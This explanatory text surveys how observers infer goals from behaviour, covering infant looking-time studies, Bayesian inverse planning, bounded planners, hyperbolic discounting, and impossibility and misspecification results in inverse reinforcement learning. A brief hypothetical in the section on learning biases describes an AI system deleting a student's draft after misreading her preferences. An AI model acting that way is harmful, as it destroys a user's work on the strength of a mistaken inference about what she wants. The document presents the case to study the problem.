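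The result with Meltzoff's machine is harder to explain away. The machine moved the same dumbbell in nearly the same way, and the children watched it just as closely. If the movement had been enough to show them what the dumbbell could do, they should have learned that from the machine too. This is good evidence that the children treated the person as trying to do something, though Meltzoff used the machine with only one of the five objects.

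### Expecting people to be efficient

To work out what someone is trying to do, a child needs some assumption about how people pursue goals. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, point out that even when we know someone's goal, they could pursue it in countless ways. A friend who wants coffee could start by planting a coffee bush, but we dismiss this possibility because we expect people to use reasonably efficient means.

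Infants may also expect an agent to take a direct path to its goal when one is available. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995), 12-month-olds watched an animation in which a small ball jumped over a barrier to reach a larger ball. Once the infants were used to this, the barrier disappeared, and the small ball either made the same jump or went straight across. Infants usually look longer at something new, but these infants looked longer at the familiar jump, as if surprised that the ball still jumped with nothing in its way. For a control group, the barrier had stood behind the small ball from the start, so the jump had never been necessary. These infants looked equally long at both movements.

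Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, pooled 15 papers on experiments of this kind, covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. When the agent had first behaved efficiently, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Looking times did not reliably differ when the agent had first behaved inefficiently. Wik also found signs that journals were more likely to publish positive results, so the true effect may be smaller.

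Liu and Spelke (2017) suggest that infants might start with a cruder expectation, for example that agents travel along flat surfaces while facing their goals. The control group's results are some evidence against this, because infants in that group might also have found the jump surprising if they had that expectation.

A study by Brandone and Wellman, which Wik reviews, tested whether infants expect efficient action after a failed attempt as well as a successful one. Infants watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball and either grasp it or fall short. The researchers then took the barrier away. Infants of 10 and 12 months looked longer when the person still reached in an arc, whether or not she had got the ball. Infants of 8 months did so only if she had succeeded. Infants may therefore come to understand failed actions slightly later than successful ones.

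Expecting agents to act efficiently also helps observers infer goals from actions that seem inefficient. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe an experiment in which an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When a blanket had kept her hands occupied, most infants who later got the box used their hands, but when her hands had been free, most used their heads. They seem to have reasoned that if she could have used her hands and didn't, using her head must have been part of her goal.

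But an observer could also conclude that she made a mistake. Both explanations are always possible for an inefficient action, and to choose between them, the observer has to compare how likely mistakes are with how likely unusual goals are.

### Weighing goals against mistakes

*Bayesian inverse planning* infers a goal from mistakes and failed attempts using the version of Bayes' rule given in the first section. For each goal, it multiplies a *prior*, the probability of that goal before any behaviour is observed, by a *likelihood*, the probability of the actions given that goal and some assumed, imperfect way of deciding. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the *posterior* probabilities of the goals.

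Suppose a walker is on a street with café A at one end and café B at the other, and we think at first that she is equally likely to want either. She takes three steps towards B and one towards A. Let a step in the right direction be worth 1 more to her than a step in the wrong one. Under the Boltzmann rule, she is then $e^\beta$ times as likely to step the right way as the wrong way, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Each step towards B multiplies the odds in favour of B by $e^\beta$, and each step towards A divides them by the same amount:

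$$\frac{P(\text{B} \mid \text{steps})}{P(\text{A} \mid \text{steps})} = \frac{e^{3\beta}}{e^{\beta}} = e^{2\beta}$$

| Assumed $\beta$ | Probability that she wants B | Chance that a walker heading for B takes exactly one wrong step in four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 88% | 42% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 16% |

The steps are the same in every row, so the observer's confidence depends only on how common she assumes mistakes are. If she thinks they are rare, a margin of two steps is nearly conclusive.

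The last column shows that the most confident observer doesn't necessarily have the best model. With $\beta = 3$, a walker heading for B would seldom err as often as this one did. The record fits $\beta = 1$ better, which favours the more modest estimate of 88%. But four steps are far too few to estimate $\beta$ reliably.

### Detours, second thoughts and errands

The formula ignores the order of the steps. If the walker takes three steps towards B and then turns back towards A, the formula gives the same answer as if she had set off the wrong way and corrected herself. Most people would see a difference, because someone who turns round may have changed her mind.

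We can allow for this by giving her a 25% chance of switching goals after each step. With $\beta = 2$ and a fixed goal, the probability that she wants B is 98% whatever the order of her steps. If she can switch, it is 95% when the step towards A came first but only 26% when it came last, so in that case assuming that goals can change reverses the observer's conclusion.

Baker and colleagues used the maze experiments mentioned earlier to test which assumptions people make. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move around a grid with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, described in the first section, people predicted a new path from old ones. The table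 shows how closely four models matched people's answers, measured by cross-validated correlation.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possibly with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last move was towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule in the last row does surprisingly well in the first experiment, because an agent on a direct path is usually moving towards its goal. It fails when the earlier part of the path matters. In some animations, the dot went around the wall although the gap was a shorter way to goal B. Its next moves fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely, since an agent heading for B would have used the gap. When the dot later turned clearly towards B, people judged B more likely. Only the model with changing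 goals matched both judgements well.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model also fitted people's judgements best with a noisier agent ($\beta = 0.5$) than the changing-goal model did ($\beta = 2$). An observer who doesn't allow for a change of mind has to treat every change of direction as a mistake, and the actions of an agent that makes so many mistakes provide less evidence about its goal.

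Subgoals create the opposite problem, because a long enough list of them fits any path. An observer who is free to add subgoals can explain away every mistake. A simplicity prior, like the one in the comparison of agents and devices, guards against this, because a subgoal then has to explain enough of the path to justify adding it. In the third experiment, people inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was longer, and when the dot passed through the same spot from several starting points. Similarly, if a colleague passes the same corner on her way home from both the office and the doctor's, we might infer that she has a reason to go there.

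The changing-goal model did worse here because it treated each detour as an arbitrary change of mind, and so predicted further arbitrary changes. The best model therefore depends on the situation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer what kind of goal an agent has as well as the goal itself.

These results show that people's judgements resemble the models', but not that the judgements are correct. The task was also easier than most real cases, because participants knew that the dots were intelligent aliens pursuing goals and, in the first two experiments, had only three goals to choose from.

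### Planners that stop thinking too soon

The Boltzmann rule assumes that an agent knows how good each action is and sometimes slips when it acts. But many failures happen because someone carries out a bad plan perfectly. For example, a person who has to get through two locked doors but has noticed only one will bring one key and get stuck at the second door.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore put the mistakes in the planning. Their model of an agent works as follows:

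1. The agent draws a random *search budget*, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops planning. With the main settings the average works out at 38.
2. It estimates the total cost of reaching the goal through each situation it could consider next. This is the cost so far plus a guess at what remains. The rule for making the guess is called a *heuristic*. In a maze, for example, it might count the squares to the goal and ignore the walls.
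3. It usually explores the most promising situation next, but with some randomness.
4. When the budget runs out, it carries out its unfinished plan and then plans again from wherever it ends up. It also plans again if something unexpected happens.

Keeping the budget separate from the heuristic lets the model represent different weaknesses. An agent with a small budget may not notice the second door until it gets there. An agent whose heuristic ignores walls may head for a gem that is close by but hard to reach, even if it plans for a long time.

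The observer then has to infer both the goal and the plan. There are too many possible plans to check them all, so the method keeps a limited set of guesses, called *particles*. Each particle contains one goal and the plan that the agent might have made for it so far. Whenever the agent moves, the method extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the particles that predicted the move. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones. It can also bring back a goal it dropped too early, or revise a plan from around the point where the plan's predictions went wrong.

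This saves a lot of computation because the observer plans only as far ahead as the agent seems to have planned. In a maze with doors, keys and gems, the method took an average of 0.86 seconds per step. A standard method, which tries to work out the best action in every situation for every goal, took 154 seconds without finding usable answers.

In one example from this maze, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent picks up only one key, uses it on the first door and gets stuck. When the agent takes the key, the method can't yet distinguish between the three gems as possible goals. It rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door to it. When the agent opens the first door on the way to the blue gem, the method identifies that gem as the goal, even though the agent will never get it.

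An observer who requires the goal to be reachable can't make this inference. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström use a common way of scoring goals, which divides the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan for that goal that includes the actions already seen. If café B is 10 steps from where a walker started, and her route so far means she will take at least 12, B scores 10/12, or about 0.83. Goals with higher scores count as more likely. But once the agent has wasted its key, no plan that includes its actions reaches the blue gem, so the true goal scores zero at best.

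Models that assume Boltzmann noise handle backtracking poorly. In another example, an agent picks up one key, carries on for a while and then goes back for a second. Eight people who watched this first thought the agent wanted the yellow gem, then changed their guess to the blue one when it turned back. The planning method's answers correlated more closely with theirs (0.99) than a Boltzmann model's did (0.80). The Boltzmann model kept giving yellow a high probability even after the agent had turned back, because it treats a step back as an ordinary slip. Over ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, the correlations were 0.89 for the planning method and 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. This was a small pilot study, but the difference is large and has a clear explanation.

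### How much of the path an observer needs

Observers often have to infer a goal before the agent reaches it, especially if they want to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method in four tasks, after a quarter, a half and three-quarters of each path. The table shows how often the method ranked the true goal first.

| Task | Possible goals | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
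| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 53% | 56% | 67% |
| Fetching a gem from a maze | 3 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Stacking lettered blocks to spell a word | 5 | 78% | 84% | 91% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 65% | 87% | 87% |

In three of the tasks, accuracy rose with the share of the path seen, but at very different rates. In the gem maze, the ranking didn't improve, though the average probability assigned to the true goal rose from 37% to 61%.

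An observer learns more from watching the agent pass the point where the routes to different goals separate than from seeing a larger share of the path. If both cafés are in the same direction and A comes first, the walker can cover most of the distance to B without giving any evidence about which one she wants. Passing A then shows that she wants B. An agent that wants others to understand it can reveal its goal sooner, for example by crossing to B's side of the street early. Persiani and Hellström call such plans *legible*, and found that making a plan more legible generally makes it less efficient.

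A method can also rank the true goal first most of the time while giving it a low probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave one version of the Boltzmann method an unfair advantage by supplying the complete paths in advance, so that it could concentrate its calculations on them. In the server task, after a quarter of the path, this version ranked the true goal first 94% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 9%, which can easily be the highest among 20 goals. The probability was so low because the method assumed a lot of noise in the agent's actions. The planning method ranked the true goal first less often, 65% of the time, but gave it an average probability of 56%.

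Most of these tests used agents that planned the way the observer assumed. When five people did the tasks instead, the method still ranked the true goal first in 79% of gem problems and 73% of block problems after three-quarters of the path. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% with simulated block-stackers that used a cruder heuristic, partly because they behaved so erratically that their goals would be hard to infer by any method.

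An observer who has seen the agent before doesn't need to start from equal priors. Doering and colleagues (2026) combine each partial route with ten earlier routes and five recent ones by the same pedestrian, because the start of a route fits many destinations. Suppose the pedestrian has gone to B on nine days out of ten. If today she takes one step towards A and $\beta = 1$, the odds are still about 3.3 to 1 that she is going to B. If the recent routes show that she has suddenly stopped visiting B, after going there often, she may believe that it has closed.

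### Mistakes that repeat themselves

All these models treat mistakes as more or less random, so a systematic bias can lead to wrong inferences about the goal. One well-known bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. A simple version divides the reward by one plus the delay.

Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to the walker and a doughnut is worth 6. The doughnut shop is four minutes from her home, and the café is two minutes beyond it. She can also reach the café in seven minutes by a route that avoids the shop. With delays in minutes, the options are worth this much to her:

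| Where she is | Doughnut | Café by the direct route | Café by the longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 6/5 = 1.20 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Outside the doughnut shop | 6 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 | – |

She sets out by the direct route because at home she prefers the café, but when she reaches the shop door she prefers the doughnut and goes in. If she expects this change, she will take the longer route, because a late meal is worth 1.25, more than the 1.20 she would get from giving in.

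An observer who allows only for Boltzmann noise will misread both walks. The obvious explanation for the first is that she prefers doughnuts. If the observer starts from even odds and each daily visit to the shop multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by $e$, they reach about 148 to 1 after five days, and every further visit makes the observer more certain. The observer will take the longer route on the second walk as a slip or a liking for that street.

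Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, whose work appeared in the first section, built the bias into the observer's model. Their program models walkers who discount hyperbolically, including some who foresee their own temptation and some who don't. It can infer that a walker who ends up with a doughnut had set out for the café. Her route can support this inference. If another doughnut shop is slightly nearer her home, in the opposite direction, someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there.

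The café may not be what she "really" wants. At the shop door she prefers the doughnut, and calling that preference a mistake gives priority to the preference she had at home. The hyperbolic model does this by assuming that she values a meal more than a doughnut when she can have either immediately. Still, it predicts her behaviour better than assuming that she always prefers doughnuts. For instance, it implies that she would choose the café if she had to order before leaving home.

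The observer could make this inference only because she already knew which bias to look for. The longer route would also make sense if the walker liked the park it runs through, or wrongly believed the direct route was closed. An observer who doesn't know how the walker makes decisions has to infer both the decision process and the goal from the same walks.

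## Can an observer learn the goal and the decision process together?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both what an agent wants and how it decides, however much of it is observed. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. An observer therefore still needs assumptions about how the agent decides, such as that it has a particular bias like hyperbolic discounting.

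### Three walkers with one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a policy as the output of a pair. A decision process $p$, which they call a planner, takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

$p$ includes everything about how the agent gets from its goal to its actions, including its biases, mistakes and the limits on its thinking. The observer has to infer the pair from $\pi$. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the complete policy and exactly how the environment works. Such an observer can predict everything the agent will do, so watching for longer would provide no new information.

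They then prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some decision process turns $R$ into $\pi$. For the proof, let $p$ be the process that returns $\pi$ for every reward function, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The policy therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

That process looks like a cheat, because it ignores the goal completely. But the same thing happens with less contrived ones. Suppose a walker goes to café B whenever it is open, to café A if only A is open, and home if both are shut. At least three kinds of walker would do this:

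| How she decides | Reward for home | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the available option with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Takes the available option with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Follows the habit "B, otherwise A, otherwise home" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first walker likes B, the second dislikes it and always does what she likes least, and the third doesn't care where she ends up. They behave identically whichever cafés are open. Testing them in new situations doesn't help, because a policy covers every situation, and we can extend all three rows to match whatever the walker would do there. Asking the walker what she likes doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. The second walker might say she loves B because that answer has the lowest reward.

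This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when we know that an agent maximises, which an observer can mostly remove by watching the agent in enough different environments. When the decision process is unknown, even watching the agent in every environment leaves every goal possible.

It matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose both cafés are open and a friend offers to take the walker somewhere. *Regret* is how far the result falls short of the best she could have had, according to her own reward function. Taking her to B gives a regret of 0 for the first walker and 2 for the second. Taking her home gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second, and taking her to A gives 1 for both. If the friend doesn't know which walker she is, the friend can't guarantee a regret below 1, which is half of the worst possible.

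The same limit holds in general. Let $V_R^\pi$ be the total reward that the helper's policy $\pi$ earns under $R$. Reversing the sign of the reward turns the best outcome into the worst, so

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = (\max V_R - V_R^\pi) + (V_R^\pi - \min V_R) = \max V_R - \min V_R$$

The right side is the largest regret possible under $R$, so the helper suffers at least half of it under at least one of $R$ and $-R$. Armstrong and Mindermann took this *half-maximal regret bound* from work by Tom Everitt and others on agents that receive corrupted reward signals. An anonymous reviewer of their paper for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) thought the bound added little to that work and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity instead.

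The bound concerns the worst case, and most of us would say that the second walker is very unlikely to exist. But to say that, we need to know how probable each decision process was before we saw any behaviour. The likelihood of a policy given a goal is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

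### Why simplicity doesn't find the goal

Scientists often face rival theories that fit all the data, and they choose the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over the angels, but we prefer it because it is simpler. The choice makes no practical difference in physics, since both theories give the same predictions, but it matters when inferring goals, because the first and second walkers behave alike and need opposite kinds of help.

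Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They construct three *degenerate pairs*, which fit the policy perfectly but tell us nothing useful about what the agent wants:

- A process that follows $\pi$ regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A process that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else.
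- A process that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else.

The reward in the second pair is Rohin Shah's trivial utility function again.

All three are short. Suppose the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour has a program $K$ bits long. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and do this" paired with a reward of zero. If these extra instructions take at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most $K + c$ bits, so it is almost as simple as the simplest pair.

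Reversing the signs is just as cheap. For any decision process $p$, define $-p$ as the process that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the walker maximises a reward that favours B. The false explanation, that it minimises the negative of that reward, adds only two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the decision process, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

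The steps of the argument aren't all equally secure:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Theorem |
| No helper can guarantee less than half the worst regret | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest pair | Theorem, if the language can express the conversions in $c$ bits |
| The reversed pair is within $c$ bits of the original | Theorem, under the same condition |
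| In any reasonable language, $c$ is small | Informal, because "reasonable" has no agreed definition |
| The pair that people would accept is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture, with supporting arguments |

The length of a program depends on the language. If a language used "0" for the true pair and a million symbols for every other pair, the simplest pair would be the true one, but nobody would choose that language without already knowing the answer. In ordinary programming languages the conversions take a few lines, so it seems safe to assume that $c$ is small. The same NIPS reviewer pointed out, about an earlier draft, that being close to the simplest pair means little if $c$ is large, because the number of pairs that close grows exponentially with $c$.

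The conjecture is the weakest step. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an effect called *anchoring bias*. An acceptable account of these people has to separate the part of each price that reflects liking from the part that reflects the irrelevant number, and the bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy doesn't contain this information. Americans and Indians explain the same acts in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So any particular way of separating bias from preference adds assumptions of its own.

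These arguments show that the pair people would accept is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than it has to be. A person's policy is very complicated too. If her behaviour comes from a decision process applied to a goal, the shortest program for her policy might compute exactly those two things. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they would have to contain it. That would refute the conjecture, but it wouldn't help an observer much, because the reversed pair would still be about as short as the true one. A brain may also have no separate part corresponding to a reward function, in which case the shortest program for the policy wouldn't contain one either.

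Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. If we also count computing time, the first degenerate pair scores no worse, since following $\pi$ takes no longer than producing it any other way. If we require the decision process and the reward to be about equally complex, we can meet this requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

The intentional stance doesn't settle the question either. It requires only that treating something as an agent predicts what it does, and *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes this from finding out which preferences to satisfy. All the pairs of goal and decision process here give the same predictions, so we can't use predictive success to choose which pair to act on.

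### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*.

A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how much we rely on assumptions about which choices are mistakes. Someone who tried heroin would probably want more of it, so an observer could infer that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake. Another observer could infer that a regular coffee drinker doesn't want coffee but can't wake up without it. We reject the first inference and take the second seriously. Behaviour alone doesn't justify treating them differently, because both fit it equally well.

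Looking inside the agent might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house that Bob can beat only if he has both of the remaining tens. That is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, from the probabilities, that her hand is better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half.

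Her call doesn't give us this evidence. We would still have to assume that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, because nothing in her brain is labelled. In practice we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. That would probably settle the question for us, but only because we already assume that she isn't trying to get the opposite of what she wants.

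The problem becomes more serious if the observer can influence the agent. Suppose a program shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy the products and infers that they like the products. One explanation is that these people are rational and the advertisements changed what they want. Another is that they want what they always did, and the advertisements disrupted their decisions. Both explanations fit everything these people do, with and without the advertisements, but the advertisements count as manipulation only under the second.

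### Learning a bias from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests how much an observer can learn under two weaker assumptions. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. People commonly underestimate how long work will take, which would explain the delay. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might decide that she enjoys writing late at night. An AI system that believed this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

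To learn such biases instead of guessing them, Shah and colleagues assume that an agent decides in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. Without this second assumption, the observer couldn't rule out an agent that minimises the opposite reward in every task, because that agent also decides in the same way across them.

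They tested both on simulated agents in small mazes with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. The agents were an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, two planners that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and a copy of each of these six with Boltzmann noise. A neural network stood in for the unknown decision process. With known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 examples and then used it to infer the goals in 1,000 others. For near-optimal agents, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted it and the inferred goals together.

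Each method's score is how much a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the most it could earn. The table shows the average score over all twelve agents.

| How the observer got the decision process | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal agent | 67% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann agent | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
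| Learned it with no starting assumption | 3% |

Both assumptions clearly helped. The last row illustrates the impossibility result, because the network with no starting assumption predicted the optimal agent's behaviour well but learned almost nothing about the agent's goal. In mazes with rearranged walls, it predicted 72% of the agent's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started from an optimal planner.

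Shah and colleagues were less encouraged than the table suggests, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. When they replaced it with a program that computed optimal plans exactly, the goals they inferred from the optimal agent's behaviour were worth 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% and 89% for the two learning methods. They concluded that using a network lost more reward than learning the bias gained. That conclusion is fair for the agents without noise, but the exact program scored only 9% on the noisy version of the optimal agent and averaged 72% over all twelve agents, well below both learning methods. An exact program with the right kind of noise might have outperformed every other method, but an observer would have to know which kind to use. Every agent was simulated, so the experiment didn't test whether real people's biases stay constant enough across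 tasks to learn.

Each method also requires information that behaviour doesn't provide. An observer who learns from known rewards has to be told what the agent wanted in the training tasks, and one who starts from an optimal planner has to assume that the agent mostly succeeds at what it is trying to do.

### Making the goal explain success

Another reply is that a goal's complexity should be justified by how much of the agent's success the goal explains, as in Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence. This rules out the degenerate pairs, because a reward of zero explains no success and the trivial utility function scores about zero on Kosoy's definition, as we saw earlier.

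The definition also excludes the walker who always picks what she likes least, because it counts only high reward as success. It therefore builds in the normative assumption that agents pursue what they value. Hardly anyone would object to this, but we supply it ourselves rather than infer it from the walker's behaviour.

The assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants is harder to accept. *Goal-directedness*, a post on judging goals by how well they explain behaviour, gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants sugar" is a reasonable explanation, but "it wants to be in the trap" ranks higher under most ways of weighing accuracy against complexity, because the trap is where the wasp ends up. An observer who makes this assumption will therefore mistake systematic failures for goals. To avoid this, the observer needs to know something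 else about wasps, such as what they eat or whether they can tell a trap from a flower.

### How much does a wrong assumption matter?

Every observer has to assume something about the decision process, and the assumption will never be exactly right. If a nearly correct assumption led to a nearly correct goal, we could live with that. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless for three common assumptions. Two of them are that the agent is optimal and that it follows the Boltzmann rule. The third, *maximum causal entropy*, is that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

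$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Such an agent may often pass up the best action in order to reach a place with several acceptable options.

An inferred reward can meet two standards of success. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger requires it to rank all policies, including the bad ones, in the same order as the true reward does. As before, the observer knows the agent's whole policy.

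| Assumption | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ |
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without an error |

Suppose three cafés are worth 5, 4 and 0 to a walker. She goes to the best one 80% of the time and to each of the others by mistake 10% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ will infer that the first café is worth about 2.1 more than each of the other two, and that those two are worth the same. This is good enough to recommend a café, but if the first one closes, the observer won't know that the second is far better than the third.

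A wrong $\beta$, by contrast, affects only the units of the inferred values when the whole policy is known, provided that $\beta$ is positive. If the true value is 2 and the observer assumes 1, every difference in value comes out twice as large and the ranking stays the same. In the previous section $\beta$ mattered a lot because it determined how much the observer could conclude from a few steps.

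The optimality assumption is fragile because it treats everything the agent does as best. Suppose a walker likes A and B equally but always turns left out of habit and ends up at B. An observer who expects her to visit both if she likes both will wrongly conclude that she prefers B. Noise is a bigger problem, and probably explains why Shah and colleagues' exact program fell from 98% to 9%.

### Small errors with large effects

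Under any of the three assumptions, an observer who is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to can infer the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) guessed that if these errors were small, the inferred reward would at least be similar to the true one, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed.

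The problem comes from potential shaping. The terms it adds to a reward cancel only if the observer has the right discount factor. If the observer assumes $\gamma_1$ and the agent uses $\gamma_2$, the added terms come to

$$\sum_t \gamma_2^t\,[\gamma_1 \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_t \gamma_2^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The last term depends on where the agent goes. It contains the error $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$, which may be tiny, but $\Phi$ can be as large as we like.

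The walker from the earlier example loses 1 by walking to the café and gets 2 for each step she stays there. Suppose her true discount factor is 0.51, but the observer assumes it is 0.5. If the observer gives the café a potential of 1,000, the inferred reward is 499 for walking there, −498 for each step of staying and −1,001 for leaving. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly with a discount factor of 0.5, but with her true discount factor of 0.51, someone with this reward would never leave home.

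Wrong beliefs about the environment have the same effect. Suppose the observer believes the walker gets a window seat half the time, and infers a reward of 1,001 for a window seat and −999 for any other. The average reward is then 1, which might be exactly right. But if the true chance of a window seat is 51%, the average is 21.

To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate remove the parts of each reward that never affect how it ranks policies, rescale what is left, and calculate the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. An observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large.

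Small errors in the observed policy can be worse. For any decision process in which similar rewards lead to similar behaviour, as with Boltzmann choice, the observer can't guarantee any distance below 1. For example, a walker who goes to B 50.1% of the time and one who goes there 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but an observer would need a very large number of visits to tell them apart. Confusing them would do little harm if both barely care where they go, but it could do much more if they care a great deal and are very bad at acting on it. The observer can't tell which is true, because that depends on $\beta$.

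These results concern what an observer can guarantee, not what usually happens. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, even when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, pursuing the goals it inferred achieved at least 70% of the possible reward for every agent. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions caused large errors in the inferred reward and better assumptions reduced them.

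A bias can even make a goal easier to infer, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole, with a reward on either side. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more.

An observer can also reduce the problem by considering fewer reward functions. The walker's absurd reward of 499 for walking and −498 for staying was possible only because we let the rewards be any numbers. If we knew that she got a reward for just one thing, such as entering B, the discount factor would no longer affect which policies were best. Skalse and Abate mention this case. The restriction helps only if the true goal is among those the observer allows. If the walker also cares about the company she finds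 inside, an observer who has ruled that out will attribute all her walks to the reward for entering B.

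## What does a satisficer's behaviour reveal?

A satisficer has a goal and may pursue it competently, but she takes the first option she finds that is good enough, so her choice depends partly on the order in which she looks at her options. An observer who treats her as a maximiser may infer the wrong ranking of those options, sometimes the exact reverse of the right one.

### Simon's model

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a chooser knows her options and their outcomes, can rank them all, and can work out which option is best. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that there was no evidence that people do, or could do, such calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He wanted a model for creatures whose knowledge and ability to calculate are limited.

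Simon's model simplifies the choice in two ways. First, the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0) instead of giving each its own number. The dividing line is her *aspiration level*. Second, she examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. His example is a man selling his house who is satisfied with any offer of at least $15,000.

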